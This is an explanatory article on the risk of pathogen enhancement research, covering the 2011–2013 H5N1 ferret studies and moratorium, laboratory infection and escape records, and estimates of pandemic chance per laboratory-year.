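# The catastrophic risk implied by continued pathogen enhancement research, and its use as a comparison for AI

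## What is pathogen enhancement research, and what is an implied risk tolerance?

Pathogen enhancement research consists of experiments that scientists expect to make a pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other agent that causes disease) more transmissible, more harmful or harder to counter. Most of the dispute about it concerns influenza viruses. Researchers hope to learn how a pandemic strain might arise in nature, so that health authorities can watch for it and prepare vaccines. Critics say that the altered virus might escape and start a pandemic, or that someone might use the published results to make a weapon.

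Michael Imperiale, a virologist who has advised the US government on pathogen enhancement research, told the science magazine Undark that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the riskiest kind (*The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*). A handful of them are in the United States, where the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, has historically funded this work.

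Governments funded pathogen enhancement experiments for years without saying how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept. One can try to infer the risk they accepted from their decision to continue. People also use this case as a comparison in arguments about advanced artificial intelligence.

### A disputed label

Most people know pathogen enhancement research as "gain-of-function research", but that phrase covers far more. The US Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) applies "gain of function" to any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, including mutations that happen in nature. The term also covers harmless bacteria that drug companies alter for use in production. Researchers writing in Think Global Health reviewed about 7,000 papers on gain and loss of function and found that most of the gain-of-function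 work did not involve the highest-risk pathogens.

The term "gain-of-function" had little to do with virology until about 2012. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's excerpt from *The shifting sands of ‘gain-of-function’ research*, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, explains that a government advisory board borrowed the term to describe two bird flu studies, and people kept using it.

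Neither side of the debate much likes the term "gain of function." In *Gain of function experiments* (2014), a journal debate, one participant complained that people were using it "somewhat pejoratively" for a small number of flu studies. Lipsitch and Inglesby supported a halt to new funding for those studies in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), but they also thought the term was too broad and likely to mislead. One expert told Undark for *Gain-of-Function Research* (2021) that people who disagree about what the term covers also disagree about what needs oversight.

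GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, noted that terms for this research had varied over the years and that debate remained. For its review, it used "gain-of-function research of concern", which it defined as research that adds, enhances or removes traits in a microorganism in ways that could raise the risk of human illness or death. Despite the term's name, research that causes a loss of function can count. In July 2026 the US government used another term, "dangerous gain-of-function research", in a funding rule. Mondaq's legal summary, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), describes this as work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving certain listed outcomes, and that could do significant harm to society.

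A better way to find the worrying experiments is to look at what comes out of them. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, gave four marks of a potential pandemic pathogen:

- It spreads efficiently among humans, or probably would.
- It causes serious disease.
- The population has no existing immunity that would blunt it.
- It differs genetically from the pathogens already in circulation.

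A pathogen with all four marks adds to the pandemic risk that nature already poses. Anthrax lacks the first mark, because an accident with it could be deadly but the outbreak would not spread around the world. Smallpox and the SARS virus probably qualify even unaltered, because neither was known to be still circulating. Lipsitch and Galvani's model case was a bird flu virus that scientists had altered so that it spread between ferrets. They did not ask for extra scrutiny of scientists who only isolate and describe viruses found in nature.

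### The H5N1 ferret studies

H5N1 is a bird influenza virus that can cause severe disease in people. In 2011, scientists did not know whether it could evolve to spread between mammals. If it couldn't, a human pandemic of H5N1 was unlikely. Virologists Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, each studied the question with sponsorship from the NIH's institute for infectious diseases.

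Each team reported altered viruses that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for humans. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, described the experiments in its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) as confirmation that H5N1 could become transmissible among mammals and so posed a pandemic threat. But the researchers themselves noted in *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), a University of Wisconsin–Madison news release, that nobody can test whether such viruses pass from human to human. Every later estimate of the danger therefore has to rest on a guess about whether they would.

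The first dispute was about publication. The NSABB read the manuscripts in autumn 2011, feared that others could use them to rebuild the viruses, and advised leaving out certain details. On 20 December the US government asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to print only the main conclusions, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). The journals were willing, if someone found a way to get the missing details to responsible scientists who needed them.

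In February 2012 the researchers presented further data at a meeting convened by the World Health Organization (WHO), and they then revised their papers. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

The two sides disagreed partly about facts. The majority thought the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. The minority disagreed, because in Fouchier's data his viruses looked about as harmful as the strain they came from. The majority also expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding useful information. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science*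 published Fouchier's in June.

Meanwhile, on 20 January 2012, 39 flu scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium. They agreed not to make H5N1 viruses that were more transmissible in mammals, or to experiment with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. In their letter, they said they needed to explain the benefits of the work and let governments review it. Another motive was worry about a government move to stop the research, which Fouchier acknowledged, according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (CIDRAP News, 2012). US funding agencies joined the moratorium.

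The moratorium was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. The WHO meeting recommended that the scientists hold off until the authorities had settled the safety conditions for further work. In October, leading researchers Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that some countries had now settled those conditions and that it was unreasonable to wait for the rest. They conceded that the benefits might not be immediate, since basic research accumulates knowledge slowly. On 23 January 2013, 40 scientists declared the moratorium over. Scientists with US funding still had to wait for new federal guidelines, but Fouchier expected to restart within weeks the part of his work that the NIH did not fund.

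The moratorium ended without a formal, independent assessment of the work's risks and benefits. *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (CIDRAP News, 2013) quotes an editorial in which *Nature*'s editors regretted this and said that a formal, quantitative risk assessment of the kind common in the nuclear industry would have made for a better debate. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the restart "premature and irresponsible" for much the same reason. Kawaoka answered that "the benefit outweighs the risks". He may have been right, but this is hard to check without agreed figures for the benefits and the risks.

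The NSABB's 12-to-6 vote was about what to publish, not how much pandemic risk was acceptable. The government had asked the board about misuse of the published information, and the board addressed accidents only in passing, when it found that both teams had worked under rigorous safety conditions. The US government addressed the risk of accidents more directly in 2014, when it paused new funding for some of these experiments.

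### Biosafety levels and the laboratory-year

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels (BSL), from BSL-1 to BSL-4, and each level adds protection for workers and the outside world. Both ferret studies took place at BSL-3+, which is BSL-3 with extra precautions but still below BSL-4.

Two competent national bodies, assessing much the same hazard within a few months of each other, disagreed about whether this was enough. Canada's public health agency decided in January 2012 that H5N1 viruses able to spread efficiently between humans required level 4. The Dutch commission on genetic modification told its government that the enhanced level 3 conditions in Rotterdam were still appropriate.

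Containment can fail when a worker catches an infection from material handled in the laboratory, which is called a laboratory-acquired infection. The infection may end with that worker. The *spread probability* is the chance that it instead leads to uncontrolled spread outside the laboratory.

Most analysts compare laboratories using the laboratory-year, which is one laboratory working for one year. Five laboratories that each run for four years make 20 laboratory-years. For example, Lipsitch and Inglesby used US records to report 4 infections at BSL-3 over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or roughly 2 infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. Some virologists dispute that reading of the records.

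Lipsitch and Galvani applied the same rate to a program of ten laboratories over a decade, or 100 laboratory-years. Each laboratory-year has a 0.998 chance of passing without an infection, so the chance that all 100 do is 0.998^100, or about 0.82. A 0.2% annual risk at each laboratory therefore becomes about an 18% chance of at least one infection over the whole program ("nearly 20%" in their paper).

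The laboratory-year is a crude unit. A room with two workers counts the same as a building with forty, and a laboratory that handles the dangerous virus for one week counts the same as one that handles it all year. Partly for this reason, a rate per laboratory-year from one set of laboratories may not apply well to another. Lipsitch and Inglesby also used full-time worker-years, with a different set of records.

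Lipsitch and Inglesby follow insurers in defining risk as probability multiplied by consequence. When the consequence is deaths, the product is the number of *expected deaths*. If an activity has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people, its expected deaths are 1,000 a year, even though in almost every year it kills nobody.

### Stated and implied risk tolerance

A *stated risk tolerance* is a level of risk an institution declares acceptable in advance. It can be numerical; for example, a government might rule that no research program may have more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of starting a pandemic. It can also be a limit in words. The United States Government (2026) declared in the purpose clause of its July 2026 policy that the potential benefits of some life sciences research do not outweigh the potential risks, and that nobody should undertake such research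 anywhere. This limit includes no probability to compare with a risk estimate. In 2014, Lipsitch and Galvani were still calling for international agreement on what risks were acceptable.

An *implied risk tolerance* is the level of risk that an institution would have to find acceptable for its conduct to make sense. Take an agency that funds 10 laboratories, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster. If the laboratories fail independently of one another, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

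1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10 ≈ 1/1,000.

The agency therefore acts as if a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 100 over ten years, were acceptable. Its officials may never have discussed either figure. If they had announced a limit of 1 in a million a year, the risk they allow would be about a thousand times that limit.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is a minimum, since the agency might have accepted more risk. If it refused to fund an eleventh laboratory because of the added danger, that refusal would also give a maximum. The figure also depends on the benefit the agency expects. An agency that accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk for research it believes will prevent pandemics has not shown that it would accept the same risk for something trivial.

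Inferring a risk tolerance requires an estimate of the risk, and any error in that estimate carries over to the inferred tolerance. If the true chance per laboratory is 1 in a million, the agency in the example has accepted a risk of only about 1 in 100,000. In January 2013, there was no agreed estimate of the risk from the H5N1 work.

Inferring a risk tolerance from conduct also requires a decision-maker whose conduct it is. In the example, one agency decides everything. But in 2012 the NIH funded the studies, an advisory board and two journals decided what to publish, the scientists declared and ended their own moratorium, and each country set its own containment rules. Even within the United States, no single law governs laboratory safety. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) describes a mixture of federal law, guidance and self-governance.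 One can add up the risk that all these bodies allowed, but it is less clear whose tolerance the total would be.

The decision-maker also has to know about the risk. Suppose the agency's officials believed the chance was 1 in 10 million a year per laboratory. By funding ten laboratories, they showed they were willing to accept 1 in a million a year, whatever the true danger was. In March 2012, the NSABB observed that no specific guidelines existed to help anyone weigh the risks and benefits of future influenza studies of this type. Officials in that position may carry on because they have judged the risk and accepted it, or because they have never worked it out, and an outside observer can't tell which.

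## How often are laboratory workers infected, and how often do pathogens escape?

Any estimate of the risk has to start from the record of past accidents, which is incomplete. The rates calculated from that record depend heavily on the denominator.

### The US records

The most widely used figures come from the US rules on "select agents", a government list of pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. Since 2002, the year after the anthrax attacks, the law has required laboratories to report any theft, loss or release of a select agent. A "release" includes a worker's exposure inside the laboratory. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) gives a total of 639 release reports from 2004 to 2010, of which 11 involved laboratory-acquired infections. None of the infected workers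 died or infected anyone else.

About 10,000 people a year had approval to handle select agents in that period, so the 11 infections come to about 1.6 per 10,000 approved workers per year. The government officials who compiled the reports thought this was low compared with the 16 to 22 illnesses per 10,000 workers in other scientific research and development, according to CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013). The comparison is a fair way to judge how safe the job is, but it is less useful for judging the danger to everyone else, because most workplace illnesses can't start an epidemic.

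The lack of onward spread from these 11 cases also doesn't show that an infection with a contagious flu virus would have stopped at the first worker. Six of the workers caught brucellosis, four caught tularemia and one caught valley fever, and these diseases rarely or never pass from person to person.

The number of reports is a poor guide to safety. Reports of thefts, losses and releases together rose from 16 in 2004 to 269 in 2010, and the officials thought this probably reflected better awareness of the reporting rules. At the US Army's infectious disease institute, nobody fell ill in 2010 or 2011, but the rate of incidents at BSL-4 rose from 0.054% of laboratory entries to 0.261% because the institute had started to record pinholes in the outer layer of gloves.

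The Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the rules, counted 215 release reports and one illness in 2023, with 8,599 people approved. In 2024 it counted 273 reports and no illnesses, with 8,902 people approved. One illness in about 17,500 worker-years is roughly a third of the 2004–2010 rate. The difference could be due to chance, because the old rate would produce about three cases on average over those two years, and one or none about a quarter of the time. The newer figures also leave out infections without symptoms, because they count only illnesses.

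The program also states that no laboratory worker has died from select agent work in a regulated laboratory since 2003. That count excludes Malcolm Casadaban, a University of Chicago researcher who died of plague in 2009 after catching it in his laboratory, because he worked with a weakened strain that was exempt from the rules.

A second US record, cited by Lipsitch and Inglesby, shows a much higher rate. It covers the in-house BSL-3 laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the NIH institute that sponsored the ferret studies. Workers there had 3 accidental infections in 634,500 person-hours between 1982 and 2003. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 317 years of full-time work, or roughly 1 infection per 100 worker-years. With so few infections, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.8 per 100.

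The NIAID rate is about 60 times the select agent rate. Part of the gap must come from the denominators, since people approved to handle select agents may seldom do so. But this would explain the whole gap only if the average approved worker spent about 33 hours a year handling them. Differences in the pathogens, the decades and the completeness of reporting probably matter too.

Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that, for their rate of 2 infections per 1,000 laboratory-years, they counted infections only at BSL-3 but divided by all registered entities, including those that worked at BSL-2 and BSL-4. This makes the rate too low. But an "entity" can be a whole university with many laboratories, which makes the rate per laboratory too high. The National Academies' *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations* lists 1,495 registered laboratories in 2010. If Lipsitch and Inglesby's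 2,044 laboratory-years cover 2004 to 2010, they average only about 290 a year. Counting individual laboratories would then cut the rate to roughly a fifth.

### Worldwide catalogues

Outside the United States, researchers mostly have to collect reports of accidents one at a time from journals and the press. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) covers 94 reports describing 309 infected people, eight of whom died. Half of the infections were with one *Salmonella* strain, and most of those came from an outbreak among students and staff in teaching and clinical laboratories. Only 42 of the 309 clearly involved pathogens in the two most hazardous of four risk groups. There was one influenza infection. The researchers attributed 69% of all infections to procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong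 protective equipment.

They also found 16 escapes, four of which stayed inside the facility. Several others, including some of the 2014 incidents at US government laboratories, infected nobody. By far the largest escape was in 2019 at a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, where expired disinfectant led to 10,528 cases of brucellosis. The plant was making vaccine, so the case has little to do with the risks of experiments, but it shows that an escape can infect thousands of people even when the pathogen doesn't spread from person to person.

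*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to 2024 and reported 712 infections. Most of the increase from 309 presumably comes from a broader search, since three extra years can hardly account for it. Research laboratories had 276 of the infections and eight deaths, and clinical laboratories had 227 infections and five deaths.

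*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. The events include research accidents, weapons programs and terrorism. Some infected nobody, and others infected only livestock. An earlier review of the medical literature had found only three of the 71. Manheim and Lewis describe their list as a lower bound. It doesn't count the workers or laboratories at risk, so dividing 71 by 42 years wouldn't give the risk per worker or per laboratory.

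### Infections that spread

In 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, became the last person known to have died of smallpox. She worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory and apparently never went into it. Nobody has established how the virus reached her. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered, and the outbreak ended there.

The SARS virus infected workers in three separate laboratory accidents within nine months, after the 2003 epidemic had ended:

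| Place and date | Contacts or people exposed | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, August 2003 | 84 | 1 |
| Taiwan, December 2003 | 74 | 1 |
| Beijing, April 2004 | 747 | 11 |

These counts are from Blacksell and colleagues. In Beijing, two researchers caught the virus and it spread into the community, where the mother of one of them died. Sources differ on how many other people it infected, and Manheim and Lewis give both 6 and 11. The three accidents happened at BSL-3 in Singapore, in a BSL-4 facility in Taiwan and at BSL-2 in Beijing.

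One of the three accidents led to onward spread, which health authorities stopped. They would probably have less success with influenza. Merler and colleagues note that SARS can take up to 10 days to cause symptoms and that people without symptoms hardly transmit it, which gives contact tracers time to reach people before they infect others. Influenza causes symptoms in one or two days, and people without symptoms may cause up to half of its spread.

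The one accident that may have caused a pandemic involved an H1N1 flu virus that appeared in 1977 and infected millions of people. It closely matched a strain from around 1950. Flu viruses mutate constantly, so if it had been circulating unseen for 27 years, it should have been quite different. It had probably been stored in a freezer. Most people over about 20 had some immunity from earlier strains, which limited the harm.

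Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that human action brought the virus back. It is less clear whether the cause was a laboratory accident, a trial of a live vaccine that had not been weakened enough, or deliberate release. The distinction matters for estimating laboratory risk, because a failed vaccine trial deliberately exposes many people to a virus that someone believes is safe, and better laboratory containment wouldn't prevent it.

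Something similar almost happened in 2004 and 2005, when a company that made test kits for diagnostic laboratories mistakenly included the strain behind the 1957 flu pandemic in kits sent to about 6,500 laboratories around the world. Most younger people had no immunity to it. There were no known infections, so a count of infections would leave this event out, although it could have been far worse than most of the accidents included.

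### COVID-19

Scientists and governments still disagree about where the COVID-19 virus came from. The case for a natural origin rests largely on the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. Many of the earliest known patients lived or worked near it, and samples from its stalls contained both the virus and genetic material from animals that can catch it. But nobody has found an animal there that was infected before the outbreak.

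One reason to suspect a laboratory origin is that Wuhan also has one of the world's main centers for research on bat coronaviruses. Another is that SARS had already infected laboratory workers elsewhere. China has not released records that could help settle the question. However, there is no public evidence that the center had the virus, or a relative close enough to have given rise to it, before the outbreak.

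Official assessments of the origin of COVID-19 remain split. In June 2025, a WHO advisory group concluded that the available evidence favored spread from animals, but that it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident without information it had requested from China. In 2023, the US National Intelligence Council and four US intelligence agencies leaned toward a natural origin, while the FBI and the Department of Energy leaned toward a laboratory origin. In January 2025 the CIA also came to favor a laboratory origin, with low confidence, and the White House endorsed that view in April.

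"Laboratory origin" could mean that a worker caught an unaltered virus while collecting samples or growing the virus in the laboratory, or that an altered virus escaped. Only the escape of an altered virus would be an accident of pathogen enhancement research, and almost all the US intelligence agencies judged in 2023 that SARS-CoV-2 was not genetically engineered.

One can still include COVID-19 in a historical base rate by counting it as a fraction of an event. Someone who thinks a laboratory origin is 10% likely counts 0.1 of a research-related pandemic, and someone at 90% counts 0.9. Spread over the roughly 50 years since 1977, this gives the following worldwide rates:

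| Credence in a laboratory origin of COVID-19 | Annual rate, leaving out 1977 | Annual rate, counting 1977 as research-related |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 45 |
| 50% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 33 |
| 90% | 1 in 56 | 1 in 26 |

If we exclude the 1977 influenza pandemic, raising the probability that COVID-19 came from research in Wuhan from 10% to 90% multiplies the estimated rate of research-caused pandemics by nine, but if we count 1977, the rate less than doubles. An estimate of how often research of any kind has started a pandemic therefore depends at least as much on whether 1977 counts as on the origin of COVID-19.

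Countries have reported over 7 million deaths from COVID-19. Even a 1% chance that the virus came from a laboratory adds 70,000 expected deaths to the historical toll, far more than the eight deaths among the 309 infected people in Blacksell and colleagues' review.

A person may think a laboratory origin is likely partly because laboratory accidents are common. If they then use that belief to argue that laboratory accidents are dangerous, they count the accident record twice.

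### What the records miss

Workers may not report accidents for fear of blame, and their institutions may not for fear of losing funding. Few countries require such reports, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. The best evidence of underreporting is an anonymous survey in Belgium covering 2007 to 2012, which Manheim and Lewis describe. Only three laboratory-acquired infections there had been publicly known. The survey found another 74 to 95, including 19 to 26 with pathogens in the second-highest risk class, such as those that cause tuberculosis and rabies.

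That is at least 25 unpublished infections for each published one. Multiplying the US select agent rate by 25 would be wrong, because US laboratories must report those accidents by law, whether or not anyone publishes them. The survey also included clinical laboratories, and only a quarter of the respondents worked at BSL-3.

Some infections go unreported even when laboratories report every case they know about. Blood tests have found antibodies in laboratory workers who never knew they had been infected. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) notes that high-containment laboratories do not routinely test workers without symptoms. Some managers think existing precautions make testing unnecessary, and others worry about cost and false alarms. If a worker with a mild flu infection passes it to a stranger on a train,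 investigators may have no evidence linking a resulting outbreak to the laboratory.

Rates outside the United States are even harder to estimate because nobody knows how many laboratories exist. Cohen and colleagues report 51 working BSL-4 laboratories in 2023, but can say only that there are at least thousands of BSL-3 laboratories. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections in Blacksell and colleagues' review. This could reflect more laboratories, better reporting, more accidents or the languages the researchers searched in. We can't separate these explanations without knowing the number of laboratories.

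Even a complete and accurate record of BSL-3 accidents might be a poor guide to the risk of pathogen enhancement research. Lipsitch and Inglesby say it could overstate the danger because most of this work takes place at BSL-3+, which may be safer, and because vaccines or antiviral drugs may protect the workers. They also warn that the US rate could be too low for countries with looser standards. A rate based on brucellosis and tularemia may also be of little use for estimating how easily workers catch an altered flu virus.

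Too few laboratories do enhancement work for their record alone to give a reliable infection rate. Cohen and colleagues cite a count of 14 laboratories that were working in 2017 on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. If all 14 worked for ten years at a rate of 2 infections per 1,000 laboratory-years, there would be about a 76% chance of no infections. If the true rate were five times higher, the chance would still be about 24%. Ten years without an infection would therefore be only weak evidence that these laboratories were safer than the rest.

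## How is the chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year calculated?

The infection rate is only the first number in the calculation. For a laboratory accident to become a pandemic, the infected worker also has to pass the virus on, and the outbreak has to grow faster than health authorities can stop it. Analysts multiply the chance of an infection by the chance that it spreads:

infection rate × spread probability = chance of a pandemic

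If the infection rate is per laboratory-year, so is the result. A second multiplication gives expected deaths:

chance of a pandemic × attack rate × world population × case-fatality ratio = expected deaths

The attack rate is the share of the population that catches the virus. The case-fatality ratio is the share of infected people who die.

Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, point out that this method works for accidents because we know roughly what has to go wrong. The benefits of research are much harder to estimate this way, since nobody can list the possible discoveries in advance. They also warn that some steps depend on numbers nobody can measure, such as the chance that an altered virus would spread widely among people. They still prefer an explicit estimate, because critics can then see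 which number they disagree with.

### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate

In 2014, Lipsitch and Inglesby applied the formula to flu viruses that scientists had altered to be both harmful and contagious. They calculated an infection rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year from the select agent records, which list 4 infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years. They used a spread probability of 5% to 60%, the range from several simple models, and noted that a more detailed simulation gave about 10% to 20%. They took the attack rate from past flu pandemics. Their case-fatality ratio ranged from 1%, for a much weakened virus, to 60%, roughly the ratio for people who catch H5N1 from birds.

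| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Spread probability | 5% | 60% |
| **Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year** | **0.01%** | **0.1%** |
| Attack rate | 24% | 38% |
| World population | 7 billion | 7 billion |
| Case-fatality ratio | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 20 million | 1.6 billion |
| **Expected deaths per laboratory-year** | **2,000** | **1.6 million** |

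At these rates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have between a 1% and a 10% chance of starting a pandemic.

The death tolls in the table come from a correction, which Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby*, published two months after the original article. The article had put the toll at 2 million to 1.4 billion. But its own inputs give

0.24 × 7 billion × 0.01 ≈ 17 million

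at the low end, which rounds to 20 million, and

0.38 × 7 billion × 0.60 ≈ 1.6 billion

at the high end. The original lower figure was therefore too small by a factor of about eight. It also didn't fit the article's own minimum of 2,000 expected deaths, because 0.01% of 2 million is only 200. The minimum of 2,000 was right all along, and the maximum rose from 1.4 million to 1.6 million. The error didn't affect the chance of a pandemic.

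Lipsitch and Inglesby sent their accepted manuscript to the NSABB in November 2014, before they published the correction (NIH, *Combined Public Comment Nov 2014*, 2014).

Most of the 800-fold range in expected deaths comes from the case-fatality ratio, which varies by a factor of 60. The spread probability varies by a factor of 12, and the attack rate by a factor of less than two. Better accident records would improve the estimate of how likely a pandemic is but do little to narrow the range of expected deaths.

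The NIAID records show one infection per 100 worker-years. Multiplying this rate by the same 5% to 60% gives a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic per full-time worker-year. For a laboratory with five full-time workers, the yearly risk would be about 25 times the risk calculated from the select agent records.

The top of that range looks too high. If 14 laboratories, each with five full-time workers, had done this work for ten years, that would be 700 worker-years. At a 0.6% chance of a pandemic per worker-year, we would expect about four pandemics, and the chance of none would be under 2%. Yet there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. At 0.05%, the chance of none would be about 70%, so the bottom of the range fits the record well enough.

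### What the estimate may get wrong

Lipsitch and Inglesby offered their figures as an illustration and gave reasons to doubt them in both directions. Besides the safer laboratories and the vaccines and antiviral drugs already mentioned, they gave three reasons why the estimate may be too high:

- A bird flu virus that becomes contagious among people might kill fewer than 1% of those it infects.
- A virus that spreads between laboratory animals may not spread between humans.
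- Researchers might build genetic safeguards into a virus to make it less able to spread among people.

The doubt about laboratory animals is the most serious of these, because the formula doesn't account for it. The spread probabilities of 5% to 60% assume that the virus is contagious among humans. If an altered virus that spreads between ferrets had only a one in ten chance of being contagious among humans, the chance of a pandemic and the expected deaths would both fall to a tenth.

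On the other side, besides the inflated denominator and some countries' looser standards, they noted that they had counted only deaths and left out nonfatal illness, economic losses, lost schooling and damage to the credibility of science.

Counting individual laboratories instead of registered institutions would lower the chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year to between about 0.002% and 0.02%. The choice of unit would matter less for the total risk from a known group of institutions, as long as the analyst used institutions throughout.

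The formula also counts only escapes through an infected worker. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The pandemic risk of an accidental lab leak of enhanced flu virus* (2020) notes that researchers may also wrongly judge a virus harmless and move it to a laboratory with less protection, or that a worker may release it on purpose. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted a full assessment to include theft and the chance that someone would use published methods to recreate the virus elsewhere. There is no usable rate for any of these risks, so analysts have mostly left them out, which makes their totals too low by an unknown amount.

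### How one infection spreads

The spread probability depends partly on how contagious the virus is. Epidemiologists describe this with R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak with an R0 below 1 dies out, while one with an R0 above 1 can grow but may still die out early by chance.

The same average can come from very different patterns of spread. Suppose R0 is 1.5. If half of infected people infect one other person and half infect two, an outbreak never dies out on its own. If nine in ten infect nobody and the tenth infects 15, the average is still 1.5, but 90% of outbreaks end with the first case.

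Merler and colleagues used census data to build a simulated population of the Netherlands, with individual people living in households and going to schools and workplaces. Simple models omit these details. In each simulation, one worker at a laboratory in Rotterdam caught a new flu virus, and they tracked who infected whom. They ran 1,000 simulations for each set of assumptions and tried values of R0 from 1.1 to 2.5, because nobody can predict the R0 of an altered virus. Past flu pandemics mostly fell between 1.3 and 2.

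An outbreak counted as contained if it ended within five months with fewer than 1,000 cases. The exact cutoff hardly mattered, because outbreaks either died out after a small number of cases or grew to more than 10,000 within five months.

With no response from the authorities, the chance of an uncontained outbreak rose from about 25% at an R0 of 1.1 to more than 80% at an R0 above 2. Merler and colleagues then simulated a vigorous response, in which the authorities isolated the laboratory, quarantined its workers' households, traced the contacts of each known case, and closed 90% of schools within 30 km for three weeks. The authorities found 60% of infected close contacts and acted three days after the first warning. This response cut the chance of an uncontained outbreak to less than 10% for viruses with an R0 below 1.5. Containment was much less likely for a virus as contagious as the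 1918 flu, with an R0 of 1.8 or more.

At the lower values of R0, most failures happened because nobody noticed the escape. If the worker, colleagues and family members seem healthy but one of them infects a stranger, doctors have no reason to suspect the laboratory. For viruses with an R0 above 1.5, the chance of this was as high as 5% when the authorities could find 60% of infected contacts, and as high as 15% when they could find only 40%. When the authorities detected the escape in time, they contained nearly all outbreaks with an R0 below 1.5.

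The laboratory's location also affected the chance of an outbreak. For viruses with an R0 below 1.5, an escape in Paris could be three or four times as likely to cause an outbreak as one in Rotterdam, even with the same response. An escape in London was three to five times as likely to cause an outbreak as one in rural Wales.

The low figures depend on a government acting very quickly on little evidence. The typical contained outbreak had only three infections. A real government might hesitate to close most of the schools around Rotterdam over three cases of flu, and even a few days' delay made containment much less likely for the more contagious viruses. On the other hand, the simulations left out antiviral drugs, which might help if the authorities could give them to much of the local population in time.

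### From one laboratory to many

A government deciding whether to allow this research needs to know the combined risk from all the laboratories. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) made an early estimate of this risk in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*. They used the same 0.2% infection rate and described the four infections behind it as undetected or unreported. This matters because doctors can isolate a worker they know is infected.

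At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years have an 18% chance of at least one escape, in which a worker carries the virus out of the building. Klotz and Sylvester put the chance that such a worker would start a pandemic at 1% to 30%. Multiplying the two gives a pandemic risk of about 0.2% to 5% over the decade.

The article gives more prominence to a worst case of 27%. Klotz and Sylvester got this figure by replacing the 0.2% with 2.4%, which raises the chance of at least one escape to 91%, and multiplying the 91% by 30%. They called this scenario "not improbable".

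The 2.4% comes from a US government risk assessment for a planned laboratory in Kansas, which put the chance of a release of foot-and-mouth virus at about 70% over 50 years. Foot-and-mouth is a disease of livestock, so this rate is weak evidence of how often workers catch flu. The government later cut its estimate for the same building to 0.11%, but a National Research Council committee objected that the new figure relied on overly optimistic assumptions about human error. The two official estimates differ by a factor of more than 600, so neither is a sound basis for a worst case elsewhere.

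There is also a mistake in the worst-case calculation, and it makes the result too low. Klotz and Sylvester multiplied the chance of at least one escape by 30%, as if there could be only one. At 2.4% per laboratory-year, there would be more than two escapes on average, and each could start a pandemic. Their assumptions imply

1 − (1 − 0.024 × 0.30)^100 ≈ 51%.

The mistake barely matters at the lower infection rate, where a second escape is unlikely.

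In 2019, Klotz tried again with more data in *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*. He searched for publications from 2012 to 2018 and found 14 institutions that had worked on bird flu viruses altered to spread between mammals, or on past pandemic strains to which people had little immunity. He then looked for infections that nobody had noticed or reported before the worker left the laboratory. The select agent records for 2003 to 2017 contained 10 such infections and 4 doubtful ones in 4,067 institution-years. Incident reports that institutions had sent to the NIH contained 13 infections in far fewer institution-years.

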